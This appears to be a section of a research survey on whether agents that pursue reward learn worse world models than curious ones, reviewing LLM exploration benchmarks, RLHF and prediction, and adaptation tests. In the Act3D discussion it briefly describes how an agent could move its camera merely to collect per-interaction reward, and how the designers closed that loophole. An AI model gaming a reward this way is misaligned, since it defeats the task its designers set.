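A language model learns to predict text that people wrote. It becomes an agent when a program lets it act, for example by typing commands, clicking on web pages or moving a camera, and gives it the result as its next input. Such an agent has learned a great deal from text before it takes its first action. If it controlled the robot from the earlier examples, it would have learned that dropped objects fall and that people keep tools in cellars, but not what is in this particular cellar. Its own behaviour can leave it short of data only about what the text does not cover, such as the layout of one building, the files on one computer or the rules of a new game.

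Reward training can affect a language model's predictions in two ways. As with any agent, it changes how the model acts and therefore what it observes. It also changes the weights that store what the model learned from text. A DreamerV3 agent has separate networks for its policy and its world model, but a language model normally uses the same weights to predict and to act. Training it to act could therefore damage its predictions even if it collected excellent data.

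### When knowledge from text misleads

Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *ExplorationBench*, built two environments whose rules contradict what a model is likely to have read. One is AlienCode, a small programming language with a partly false manual. For example, list positions start from zero according to the manual, but they actually start from one. Ten recent models each read the manual and ten worked examples, then ran up to 48 test programs of their own over four rounds. Their weights stayed fixed, so they could learn only from the results in their context. They then attempted 70 new tasks without access to the environment.

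Before exploring, no model solved more than 15.7% of the tasks in any run. After exploring, the models solved between 12.9% and 89.0% in their best runs, and Claude Opus 5 solved the most. Reasoning did not make up for missing data, as models that had the same number of turns to think but saw no results solved at most 11.0%.

The choice of test programs also mattered. The median score was 67.4% when models chose their own programs, 41.2% when they received a replay of the programs and results from their own best run, and 5.7% when they received programs generated at random from templates. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues conclude that exploration works best when a model designs its own experiments. However, the 67.4% uses each model's best of three runs, while each replay was a single run. When each model's three runs are averaged, the median is 43.0%, close to the 41.2% for replays. Choosing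 programs may still help somewhat, because the replays used programs from the best run, but the evidence that the programs must be informative is much stronger.

The other environment, a system of formal proofs called AlienLogic, shows the effect of missing data more clearly. Every model solved at least 95.7% of its tasks when given the complete rules, but none solved more than 81.0% after exploring. In AlienCode, by contrast, models often failed to use rules they knew, solving only 73.4% of tasks for which they had correctly stated every required rule.

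### What reward training does to the weights

*Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) provides the best-known evidence that training a model to act harms its predictions. It compares the base versions of Llama 2 and OLMo, which had learned only to predict text, with versions trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model for answers that people prefer. On nine collections of text, including web pages, scientific articles and chat conversations, the RLHF models were consistently worse at predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). They remained worse after both kinds of model were trained further on that text.

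The proposed explanation is that an agent writing a long answer has to make its own future text predictable, while a predictor has to preserve the real uncertainty about what people will write. Suppose 70% of documents continue one way and 30% another. A model that gives these continuations probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 has an average error of 0.88 bits. A model that gives them 0.95 and 0.05 has an average error of 1.35 bits, though it may write more coherently. Consistent with this explanation, when the RLHF model answered the same prompt 100 times, the most common sequence of ten words or word parts appeared in about 60 of the answers on average.

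But a chat model's next-token probabilities are also its policy for writing, so a model that predicts other people's text badly may have learned to write differently without forgetting how the world works. The further training makes this less likely, but *Predicting vs. Acting* does not rule it out. Llama 2 Chat had also learned from example answers before its reward training, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of reward.

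In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared reinforcement learning with imitation of example answers as ways to teach language models and robot-control models new tasks. When the two methods reached similar performance on the new task, reinforcement learning preserved earlier abilities significantly better. They found that forgetting depended on how far the model's behaviour on the new task had moved from its original behaviour, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

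A small example shows why imitation and reinforcement learning can differ. Suppose a model answers a question by correct method A 30% of the time, by correct method B 10% of the time, and wrongly otherwise. The smallest change that makes it always right keeps the ratio of A to B, so the model uses A 75% of the time and B 25%. This new policy has a divergence of 1.3 bits from the old one. If all the example answers use B, imitation pushes the model towards always using B, which would give a divergence of 3.3 bits. Reinforcement learning reweights answers the model already produces, so it tends to stay closer to the smallest change.

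*Retaining by Doing* (2025) also reports less forgetting with reinforcement learning than with imitation, but finds only a moderate correlation of 0.52 between divergence and forgetting. Imitation caused less forgetting when the examples were answers a model had produced during reinforcement learning. Part of the difference therefore seems to come from whose answers the model trains on.

These experiments measure performance on other tasks, not the prediction of arbitrary text, so they do not contradict the 2024 result. They are evidence against a general rule that reward destroys what a model knows. The effect also depends on what is rewarded. In *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025), a model reasons before predicting the next token of a text and is rewarded if the prediction is correct. The resulting model predicted text more accurately than the comparison models at every level of difficulty.

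### Free exploration, then an altered world

Reward training also affects the data an agent collects, which matters most when the environment is new. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proposes WorldTest, a procedure for measuring what an agent learns from such an environment. The agent first interacts freely, without reward, and can reset the environment at any time. It is told what type of test will follow but not the details. It must then act in an altered version of the environment, where success depends on having learned how the original works.

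AutumnBench applies this procedure to 43 small grid worlds, including simple games and simulations of things like plant growth. Each has three tests, for 129 tasks in all:

- choosing the right picture, out of six, for a hidden part of the grid
- finding the moment at which one of the world's rules changes
- bringing part of the grid into a given arrangement, with no more resets

The study compared 517 people with five models, and later added Claude Opus 4.6. The table also gives the share of each world's conditional rules that took effect at least once while the person or model explored.

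| | Score | Rules observed |
|---|---|---|
| People | 90.2% | 92.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.9% | not reported |
| o3 | 27.5% | 78.4% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 25.6% | 82.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19.9% | 70.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.4% | 74.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 15.7% | 69.3% |

The human score is higher than a typical participant's. Twenty people attempted each task, and Warrier and colleagues used the 80th percentile of their scores to represent someone who was making an effort. Each model had a single attempt.

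Resets and deliberate waiting each made up 12.5% of the different actions people tried, but the two together made up less than 7% for each of the original five models. Claude 4 Sonnet did not reset the environment at all in 31 of the 43 worlds. After a reset, people tended to repeat nearly the same actions with a small variation, which is a good way to isolate the effect of one change. The models' actions before and after a reset were much less similar.

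Poor exploration explains only part of the gap. Models tended to score higher in worlds where they had seen more of the rules in operation, but the correlations were between 0.29 and 0.40, which accounts for at most 16% of the variation in scores. The original models saw most of the rules at work and still failed most of the tests. Warrier and colleagues report that the models often kept to their original rules when observations during the test contradicted them. Accurate dynamics alone were not enough to match people either, since an artificial agent with access to each world's actual program still did significantly worse than people on all three kinds of test.

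AutumnBench cannot show whether reward training made the models explore badly, because it does not compare them with versions that lacked such training.

### Playing for a score

*Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models in 20 text games with hidden and often perverse rules. In one game, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion, but hard work does not. Agents played each game five or ten times and could use what they had learned in earlier rounds. Unlike the explorers in AutumnBench, they were scored after every round, so a risky experiment could lose them points.

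Eleven models ran in the same agent program, and their average best score per game ranged from 34.0 for GPT-5 Mini to 80.1 for Claude Opus 5.5. The best human player in each game had an average best score of 84.3, but this comparison favours people because each of those players was chosen from 21 to 30 for having the highest score. Over all rounds, Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 61.0 and those players averaged 53.5. One would expect the players to have higher best scores but a lower overall average if they experimented more.

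Agents also varied their actions less than people did. In games that stayed the same from round to round, the average similarity between one round's actions and the next was 0.66 for agents and 0.54 for people. After a round with a lower score, people set a new personal best in the next round 33% of the time, compared with 22% for agents. The human figures come from the three players with the highest peak scores in each game, so the selection probably favours people who set new records.

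Some agents stopped exploring once they had found something that partly worked. In a game about combining ingredients to make gems, Claude Opus 5 failed several times in one run, concluded that more valuable gems were impossible, and kept repeating the recipes it knew. This is the same pessimistic error that traps greedy agents. In another run, the agent had plenty of opportunities to collect the missing data, but its memory system turned a single failed combination into a written instruction to avoid many untried ones, including one that would have worked.

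Some agents also had trouble because they knew what had worked but not why. When the characters or objects changed between rounds but the rules did not, they chose the same menu position as before, even though the menu had changed.

### Paying an agent to look around

An agent rewarded only for a correct answer still has a reason to explore if it needs more information to answer correctly. In *Learning to Think and Explore in 3D World*, Li, Wang and Vasconcelos (2026) trained a vision-language model, which takes both images and text, to answer questions about scanned rooms. The model, Act3D, is given one picture and can then move or turn the camera up to twelve times before it answers. They first trained it to imitate examples of another model's exploration, then used reinforcement learning with rewards that did not specify where it should look.

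Training improved Act3D most on the questions that needed the most exploration. It was 16.3 percentage points more accurate on these than the model it started from, and reinforcement learning contributed 10.9 of those points. On the questions that needed the least exploration, it was 0.6 points more accurate. Here, pursuing reward led the agent to collect more useful data, much as the far-sighted agent reads the note in the side room before it tries the dangerous action.

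The study also tested a reward of 0.05 for each interaction with the scene. The average number of interactions per question rose from 5.1–6.3 to 9.4–10.1, depending on the benchmark. Accuracy rose by up to 6.4 points on all three benchmarks outside the training domains but fell by 0.3 to 2.3 points on the three within them.

One possible reason is that the agent had already learned how much to look in familiar kinds of scene, so the additional views mostly hindered it. In unfamiliar scenes, habits learned from reward may have led it to stop looking too soon.

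At 0.05 each, twelve interactions earn 0.6, more than the maximum of 0.5 for a correct answer. To stop the agent from moving the camera just to earn reward, Act3D's full reward credits interactions only when the final answer is correct. It also gives the whole 0.6 at once if the object in question has come into view, so further looking earns nothing more.

### Real gains from false predictions

Several recent methods train language-model agents directly to predict the results of actions. In *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026), the model learns to reason about a history and an action and predict the next observation, before any training on task success. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) reports that training of this kind raised the accuracy of an agent's predictions during reasoning from 69.9% to 78.3%. In one example, the trained agent correctly predicted that a change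 to a mail server's settings would fail and chose a fix that worked.

It is tempting to conclude that such agents act better because they predict better. But training on predictions can also change how a model reasons, how often it repeats itself and whether it writes valid commands. Che, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, set out to separate these effects. They trained a language model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 20,000 recorded transitions from ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. For each transition the model wrote eight predictions, and the training made those with above-average rewards more likely. Three versions differed only in the reward:

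- With true targets, a prediction earned a reward if it closely resembled what had really happened next.
- With mismatched targets, it had to resemble an observation from a different transition.
- With random rewards, a coin flip decided.

The table gives the accuracy of each model's predictions about new transitions, followed by its success at household tasks. Success in 64 attempts means at least one attempt succeeded. In one test the model could choose from a list of available actions, and in the other it had to write its own commands.

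| Training | Accurate predictions | 1 attempt, list | 64 attempts, list | 1 attempt, no list | 64 attempts, no list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | 11.5% | 56.2% | 0.02% | 1.1% |
| True targets | 57.0% | 37.3% | 83.9% | 9.0% | 52.9% |
| Mismatched targets | 27.3% | 34.6% | 83.2% | 14.5% | 70.8% |
| Random rewards | 52.8% | 30.4% | 87.2% | 14.3% | 74.1% |

In the first two rows, training with true targets raised accuracy by 11 points and more than tripled first-attempt success, a gain of 25.8 points. Training with mismatched targets left the model much less accurate than it had been before training, but first-attempt success still rose by 23.1 points, about nine tenths of the gain with true targets. Most of the improvement must therefore have come from something other than better predictions. Without the list, the model trained with true targets was the least successful of the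 three trained models.

The other source seems to be a change in how the models chose actions. The untrained model failed to carry out any action on 63% of its steps when it had the list, often because its command was invalid, and spent 25% of its steps in loops. All three kinds of training reduced failed actions to below 20% and loops to below 4%. The trained models also compared alternatives more often before acting. It is unclear why random rewards produce these changes, but an agent that fails to act so often can improve a great deal without learning anything new about its environment.

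True targets may still contribute something. When the model had the list, they gave the highest first-attempt success, 6.9 points above random rewards. Che and colleagues also shuffled the rewards among the eight predictions, so that a prediction could receive the reward earned by another. With the list, this lowered first-attempt success by 8.9 points for true targets and 2.8 points for mismatched ones. Giving each prediction its own reward therefore helped in both cases, but more when the targets were true. Mismatched targets also carry information, because they are real observations and show the model what kinds of objects and events the environment contains.

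The same pattern appeared in ScienceWorld, a text simulation of science experiments. True targets raised prediction accuracy from 36.7% to 71.7% and mismatched targets lowered it to 10.1%, but first-attempt success stayed below 2% in every condition. On VisualWebArena, where a related model uses websites, random rewards raised the share of tasks solved within 64 attempts from 34.8% to 39.8%, a gain of ten tasks out of 201, with an uncertainty range of one to nineteen.

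In ALFWorld, every version trained on the same transitions, which another model had collected, so the experiment does not compare ways of exploring. It is relevant to the fourth premise, that errors in a world model reduce reward, and adds to the earlier evidence of objective mismatch that prediction accuracy and success can fail to rise together. It also used small models in settings where basic mistakes were common. A stronger agent that rarely loops or writes invalid commands has less to gain from such side effects, and accurate predictions may matter more for it.

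There is some evidence that predicting the next state helps. In *Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?* (2025), a small model played Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. It succeeded 36.3% of the time when its reasoning contained both a plan and a prediction of the next state, and 25.6% of the time with only a plan. Because this comparison removes the prediction altogether, it doesn't show how much of the gain depends on the predictions being right. Training a version on false next states would test this.

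## What a comparison of the two objectives can and cannot show

Suppose an agent that pursues reward learns model R, and an agent that acts to improve its predictions learns model P. Model R gets 1% of its predictions wrong on the rewarded path and 40% wrong elsewhere. Model P gets 5% wrong everywhere. If 95% of the test cases lie on the path, R's error rate is 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 40% = 2.95%, which is lower than P's 5%. If only half of the cases lie on the path, R's error rate is 20.5% and P's is lower. The two error rates are equal when about 90% of the cases lie on the path.

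We can't say which agent has the better world model until we specify the test distribution, meaning which situations count and by how much. The exception is when one agent's model is at least as accurate as the other's in every situation, because it is then at least as accurate overall under any weighting.

No choice of weights is neutral. Weighting situations by how often the reward-seeker visits them favours R, while weighting them all equally favours P but may give most of the weight to places like the side room, which never affect reward. Weights could also reflect how often a planner queries the model about each situation. If the planner compares four actions at each step and only one stays on the path, three quarters of these predictions are off the path and R's error rate is 30.25%. Many of those errors are harmless, though, because the planner would reject the other three actions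 anyway.

### What each measure mixes together

The easiest measure to collect is the model's loss on the agent's own trajectories. Chen and colleagues used it to detect when an agent strayed into states its model had not learned. But it is a poor way to rank models, because each model is evaluated on different data, and an agent that never leaves a dark room gets a perfect score. In Freeway, a video game about crossing a road, one passive agent had a low model loss but played badly. Chen and colleagues suggest that each collision sent the agent back to the familiar starting point before errors could build up.

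A shared test set removes this problem, but its source can still favour one of the models. *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* (Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, 2026) tested three kinds of agent on the same 1,000 episodes of random behaviour per environment. Starting from the beginning of an episode, each model used the recorded actions to predict its own latent state several steps ahead. The paper compared this prediction with the latent state that the model inferred from the real observations. A score of 100% means that the two always agree.

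The table shows two of the agents on a version of cart-pole in which the pole starts hanging down and the agent has to swing it up. TD-MPC2 learns its model and controller with the task's reward, while LeWM learns its model without reward and then plans with it. Both agents received one image at a time, together with the true velocities.

| Agent | Agreement after 10 steps | Agreement after 30 steps | Reward |
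|---|---|---|---|
| TD-MPC2 | 79.5% | 5.0% | 865 |
| LeWM | 99.3% | 94.4% | 195 |

LeWM is far better by the first two measures and far worse by the third. According to Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, its reward is low partly because swinging the pole up takes more than 30 steps, so good predictions over 30 steps are not enough to plan the whole movement. The random test episodes may also put TD-MPC2 at a disadvantage, since random pushes probably seldom balance the pole, whereas a successful agent keeps it balanced most of the time. The result shows that high reward does not imply accurate long predictions, but it is only weak evidence about which objective leads to better data, because the two agents also differ in their training losses and in how they choose actions.

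Reward on the original task depends on the policy, the planner and the value estimates as well as the model. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider showed this by planning with the exact cart-pole simulator and adding errors to it. When they added noise to the simulated transitions, reward fell along with prediction accuracy. When they instead kept the transitions exact and added noise to the encoder, which turns observations into latent states, prediction accuracy collapsed but reward could stay high. Reward can also rise without better predictions, as it did for the language-model agents trained on mismatched targets. A test on the original task also favours the agent that practised it.

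Reward on new tasks is a better measure of whether a model is reusable, but the result depends on which tasks the experimenter picks. In *Don't Change the Algorithm, Change the Data*, Yarats, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2022) collected data with nine methods that ignored the task reward, including random actions. They then labelled the data with the rewards for particular tasks and trained policies on it. For a simulated two-legged robot, data from an agent that sought unfamiliar states led to 106% better performance, on average across standing, walking, running and flipping, than data from an agent that had learned to stand.

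They also collected data with a mixture of task reward and exploration reward. Data from a robot rewarded for standing were useful for learning to walk, but data from a robot rewarded for running forwards were much less useful for learning to run backwards. Standing is part of walking, whereas running forwards and running backwards involve very different states. Someone who tested only one of these pairs could conclude that mixed rewards produce useful data for a new task, or that they don't, depending on the pair.

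Decoding from internal states can reveal knowledge that doesn't show in an agent's behaviour. But a successful decoder shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it to predict correctly. When Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider added noise to the simulator's transitions, a decoder could still read the current state perfectly from the planning model, even though the model's predictions were wrong. The result also depends on the decoder, as it did for the Manhattan networks.

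Warrier and colleagues propose testing agents on questions about the environment as a whole, such as whether one state is reachable from another. A single set of trajectories may not be enough to determine the answer. These tests can reveal gaps in the agent's world model that an average prediction error hides, but someone still has to decide which questions matter.

### Changing one reward after training

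A more targeted test is to change one fact that should alter the agent's plans and check whether they change. Harm van Seijen and colleagues introduced such a test, Local Change Adaptation (LoCA), in 2020. Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues simplified it in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (2022).

The environment has two rewarding places, T1 and T2. At first T1 gives a reward of 4 and T2 gives 2, so the best policy from almost everywhere is to go to T1. The reward at T1 then drops to 1, but nobody tells the agent. From then on, it trains only in a small zone around T1 that it cannot leave. The experimenters test it from starting points all over the environment. To do well, it has to learn the new reward at T1, remember T2 and the way there, and change its plans for places it has not visited since the change.

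Wan and colleagues tested DreamerV2 and PlaNet, an earlier agent that plans with a similar world model, on a simulated arm with two targets. Both learned the original task but failed to adapt when the reward changed. When the agents kept all their old data, the model continued to overestimate the reward at T1. When the experimenters deleted the old data at the time of the change, the model learned the new reward at T1 but forgot the rewards elsewhere.

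A simple calculation shows why old data are harmful here. Suppose the model predicts the average reward in its stored visits to T1, and a fraction $f$ of those visits date from before the change. The prediction is

$$4f + 1(1-f) = 1 + 3f,$$

which is above 2 as long as more than a third of the visits are old. Until then, an agent equally far from both places will keep choosing T1.

Performance on the original task did not predict these failures. Wan and colleagues compared three simple agents with tabular models in a small grid world. All three learned the first task about equally well, but only one adapted. Another had a model that predicted two steps ahead from a single action, so its predictions depended on the agent still following its old policy. The third updated its value estimates only for the state it was in, so what it learned near T1 never changed its plans elsewhere.

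*Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues, 2023) later fixed the problem in simple environments by changing which data the buffer discards. When a new observation arrives and the buffer already has enough data from similar states, the buffer drops the oldest of those instead of the oldest data overall. This removes old rewards at T1 but keeps data from T2. Both PlaNet and DreamerV2 then adapted. In a car-driving task, a simpler agent adapted with about 30,000 stored transitions, whereas the same agent with an ordinary buffer failed even when it kept all 4.5 million.

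Alver, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and Precup (2024), in *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, used separate reward predictors for different regions and updated only the one affected by the change. The ordinary agents still failed, but the agents with separate predictors adapted faster than those with the modified buffer, including in versions of the task with noisy rewards and a zone around T1 that became slippery.

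In the first phase of LoCA, the agent starts from random places throughout the environment, so even a purely reward-driven agent gets broad data. LoCA therefore tests whether an agent can keep its model up to date and plan with it, not whether it can collect the data it needs. The original failures are not evidence that reward-seeking leaves an agent short of data. Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues stress that LoCA is an analytical tool, not a benchmark, and that their environments were easy to explore.

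LoCA would be relevant to data collection if every episode in its first phase began near T1. A reward-driven agent might then never find T2, in which case no choice of buffer could help it after the rewards change. Comparing this version with the original would separate failures caused by missing data from failures to remember or use data.

### What to hold equal

If two agents differ in several ways, a better result for one does not show that its objective was the cause. A fair comparison has to control at least the following.

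- **Amount of data.** The count should include steps spent exploring before the task begins and any test episodes that influence training. The agents should also have the same starting states and the same freedom to reset the environment.
- **Model size and training time.** A small model trained on broad data may have less capacity left for the rewarded path. Chen and colleagues used the same model size throughout, with 18 million adjustable parameters per agent, whereas the Manhattan networks were not all the same size.
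- **Planner.** A planner that searches widely depends on predictions about more situations than a policy that repeats familiar actions. Each model should therefore work with the same planner, and ideally with more than one.
- **Prior knowledge.** An agent that already knows the reward function, or has read about the environment, needs different data from one that starts with nothing.
- **Tuning.** If an experimenter tries five exploration weights and one version of the reward-driven agent, the curious agent has five chances to do well.

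Choosing the weight with the best measured score can produce an apparent advantage from noise alone. Suppose five weights are equally good, and each measured score has a standard error of 10 points. The highest score will, on average, be about 12 points above their true performance. The experimenter can avoid this by choosing the weight on one set of runs and measuring performance on another, and should count the steps used for tuning as exploration steps.

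Even a comparison that holds everything else equal needs more than one setting, because the ranking of data sources can change between settings. In most experiments, Yarats and colleagues gave every data collector the same budget of a million steps. They trained five learners on the collected data. TD3, an ordinary reinforcement-learning method, worked best on the exploratory data, while a version of TD3 that stayed close to the recorded behaviour worked best on data from reward-driven agents. The best exploration method also changed as the budget grew from 100,000 steps to 10 million.

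### Small worlds, few runs and single rewards

Most of the controlled experiments use small simulated worlds, which can bias the comparison in either direction. If a world is small enough, pursuing reward takes the agent nearly everywhere, so curiosity adds little. But a small world also has few states that are irrelevant to reward, so a curious agent spends fewer steps on them than it would in a large world. Suppose 100 states matter for reward, another 100 do not, and an agent divides 100,000 steps evenly among them. Each state that matters gets 500 visits. With 10,000 irrelevant states instead of 100, each state that matters gets only about 10.

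The content of an environment can also reverse the ranking of curiosity and random behaviour. In the noisy pixel grid of *Curiosity-Critic*, random moves worked much better than seeking prediction errors. *Learning to See through Action* reports the opposite for a simulated robot that trained a vision model on the images it collected. Compared with curiosity about images alone, the vision model's error after 10 million steps was 25.9% higher with random exploration and 3.7% lower when the robot sought the world model's prediction errors. For a robot arm that had to reach a target, Yarats and colleagues found that random actions produced better data than any of the exploration methods, because those methods sent the arm outside its workspace.

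Small numbers of runs add further uncertainty. Chen and colleagues generally used three runs per condition, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider four, and Yarats and colleagues ten. With three runs each, the clearest possible result is that every run of one method beats every run of the other, which would happen by chance one time in ten if the methods were equally good. Chen and colleagues ran into this problem when a passive agent seemed to estimate values accurately despite performing badly at picking up and placing an object. The mismatch disappeared when they repeated the task with three runs.

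An experiment with one reward function, however large and careful, cannot show what reward maximisation does in general. For any fixed rule of behaviour, a designer can write a reward function that gives the agent a reward of 1 whenever it follows the rule. The rule could be to stand still or to visit every room in a house, so whether reward maximisation produces narrow or broad data depends on the reward function.

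The same applies to results that favour reward-seeking. The guarantee Letcher and colleagues prove, for example, depends on which set of reward functions the agents trained on. A single experiment can refute a universal claim, such as "pursuing reward always leaves the model short of data". To estimate how often pursuing reward has this effect, an experimenter needs many reward functions and a reason to think they resemble the ones people will use.

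### An experiment that would discriminate

A more informative experiment would separate data collection from learning. Several kinds of agent would collect data in the same environment for the same number of steps. The same kind of learner would then train a new world model on each dataset and plan with it. Yarats and colleagues came closest to this design, but their learners did not use world models, and few of their datasets came from reward-driven agents.

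The collectors could include reward-driven agents with short, medium and long horizons, each trained on ten different reward functions. Four others would ignore those rewards: one would seek ensemble disagreement, one would seek learning progress, one would act at random, and one would pursue a long series of randomly chosen goals. The experimenter could mix the datasets afterwards. Yarats and colleagues did this and found that replacing a quarter of the task data with exploratory data was nearly as good for new tasks as replacing all of it.

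The environment should contain a large reward that is hard to find, a complicated room that never affects reward, and a source of pure noise. The experimenter would test every model on held-out data from every collector and publish all the errors instead of a single ranking, so that readers could decide how much each error matters. The other measures would be reward on the original task, reward on tasks that no collector had pursued, adaptation to a LoCA-style change, and decoding.

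Different results would support different explanations:

- If agents with long horizons find the hidden reward and agents with short horizons do not, the gap in the data comes from short-sightedness and not from pursuing reward.
- If the reward-driven data cover less of the environment but lead to equally accurate predictions elsewhere, the learner has generalised well enough to make up for the narrow data.
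- If those predictions are worse but the agent does equally well on its original task, the errors matter only for other tasks.
- If a far-sighted agent's data lead to worse plans even for its own reward, the case against reward-seeking is much stronger.

Repeating the comparison in environments of three sizes would show whether the differences between the objectives grow or shrink as there is more to discover. With a fixed budget of steps, a curiosity-driven agent might do best in the medium-sized environment and badly in the largest, where it could spend most of its time on things that never matter.

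A learner trained on a fixed dataset cannot test its own plans, so it may fail with data that were good enough for the agent that collected them, as happened with the tandem agents. A second version of the experiment should therefore let every learner add the same small amount of its own experience.

The first version is large but feasible. In each of ten repetitions at each of three environment sizes, the reward-driven agents would produce 30 datasets and the other collectors four, making 1,020 in total. Each dataset would need one run to collect it and another to train a model on it, or 2,040 runs altogether. Chen and colleagues carried out about 2,000 runs in 20,000 hours on graphics processors, so these runs would need a similar amount of computing time if each took as long as theirs. Training policies for the new tasks would add to that.
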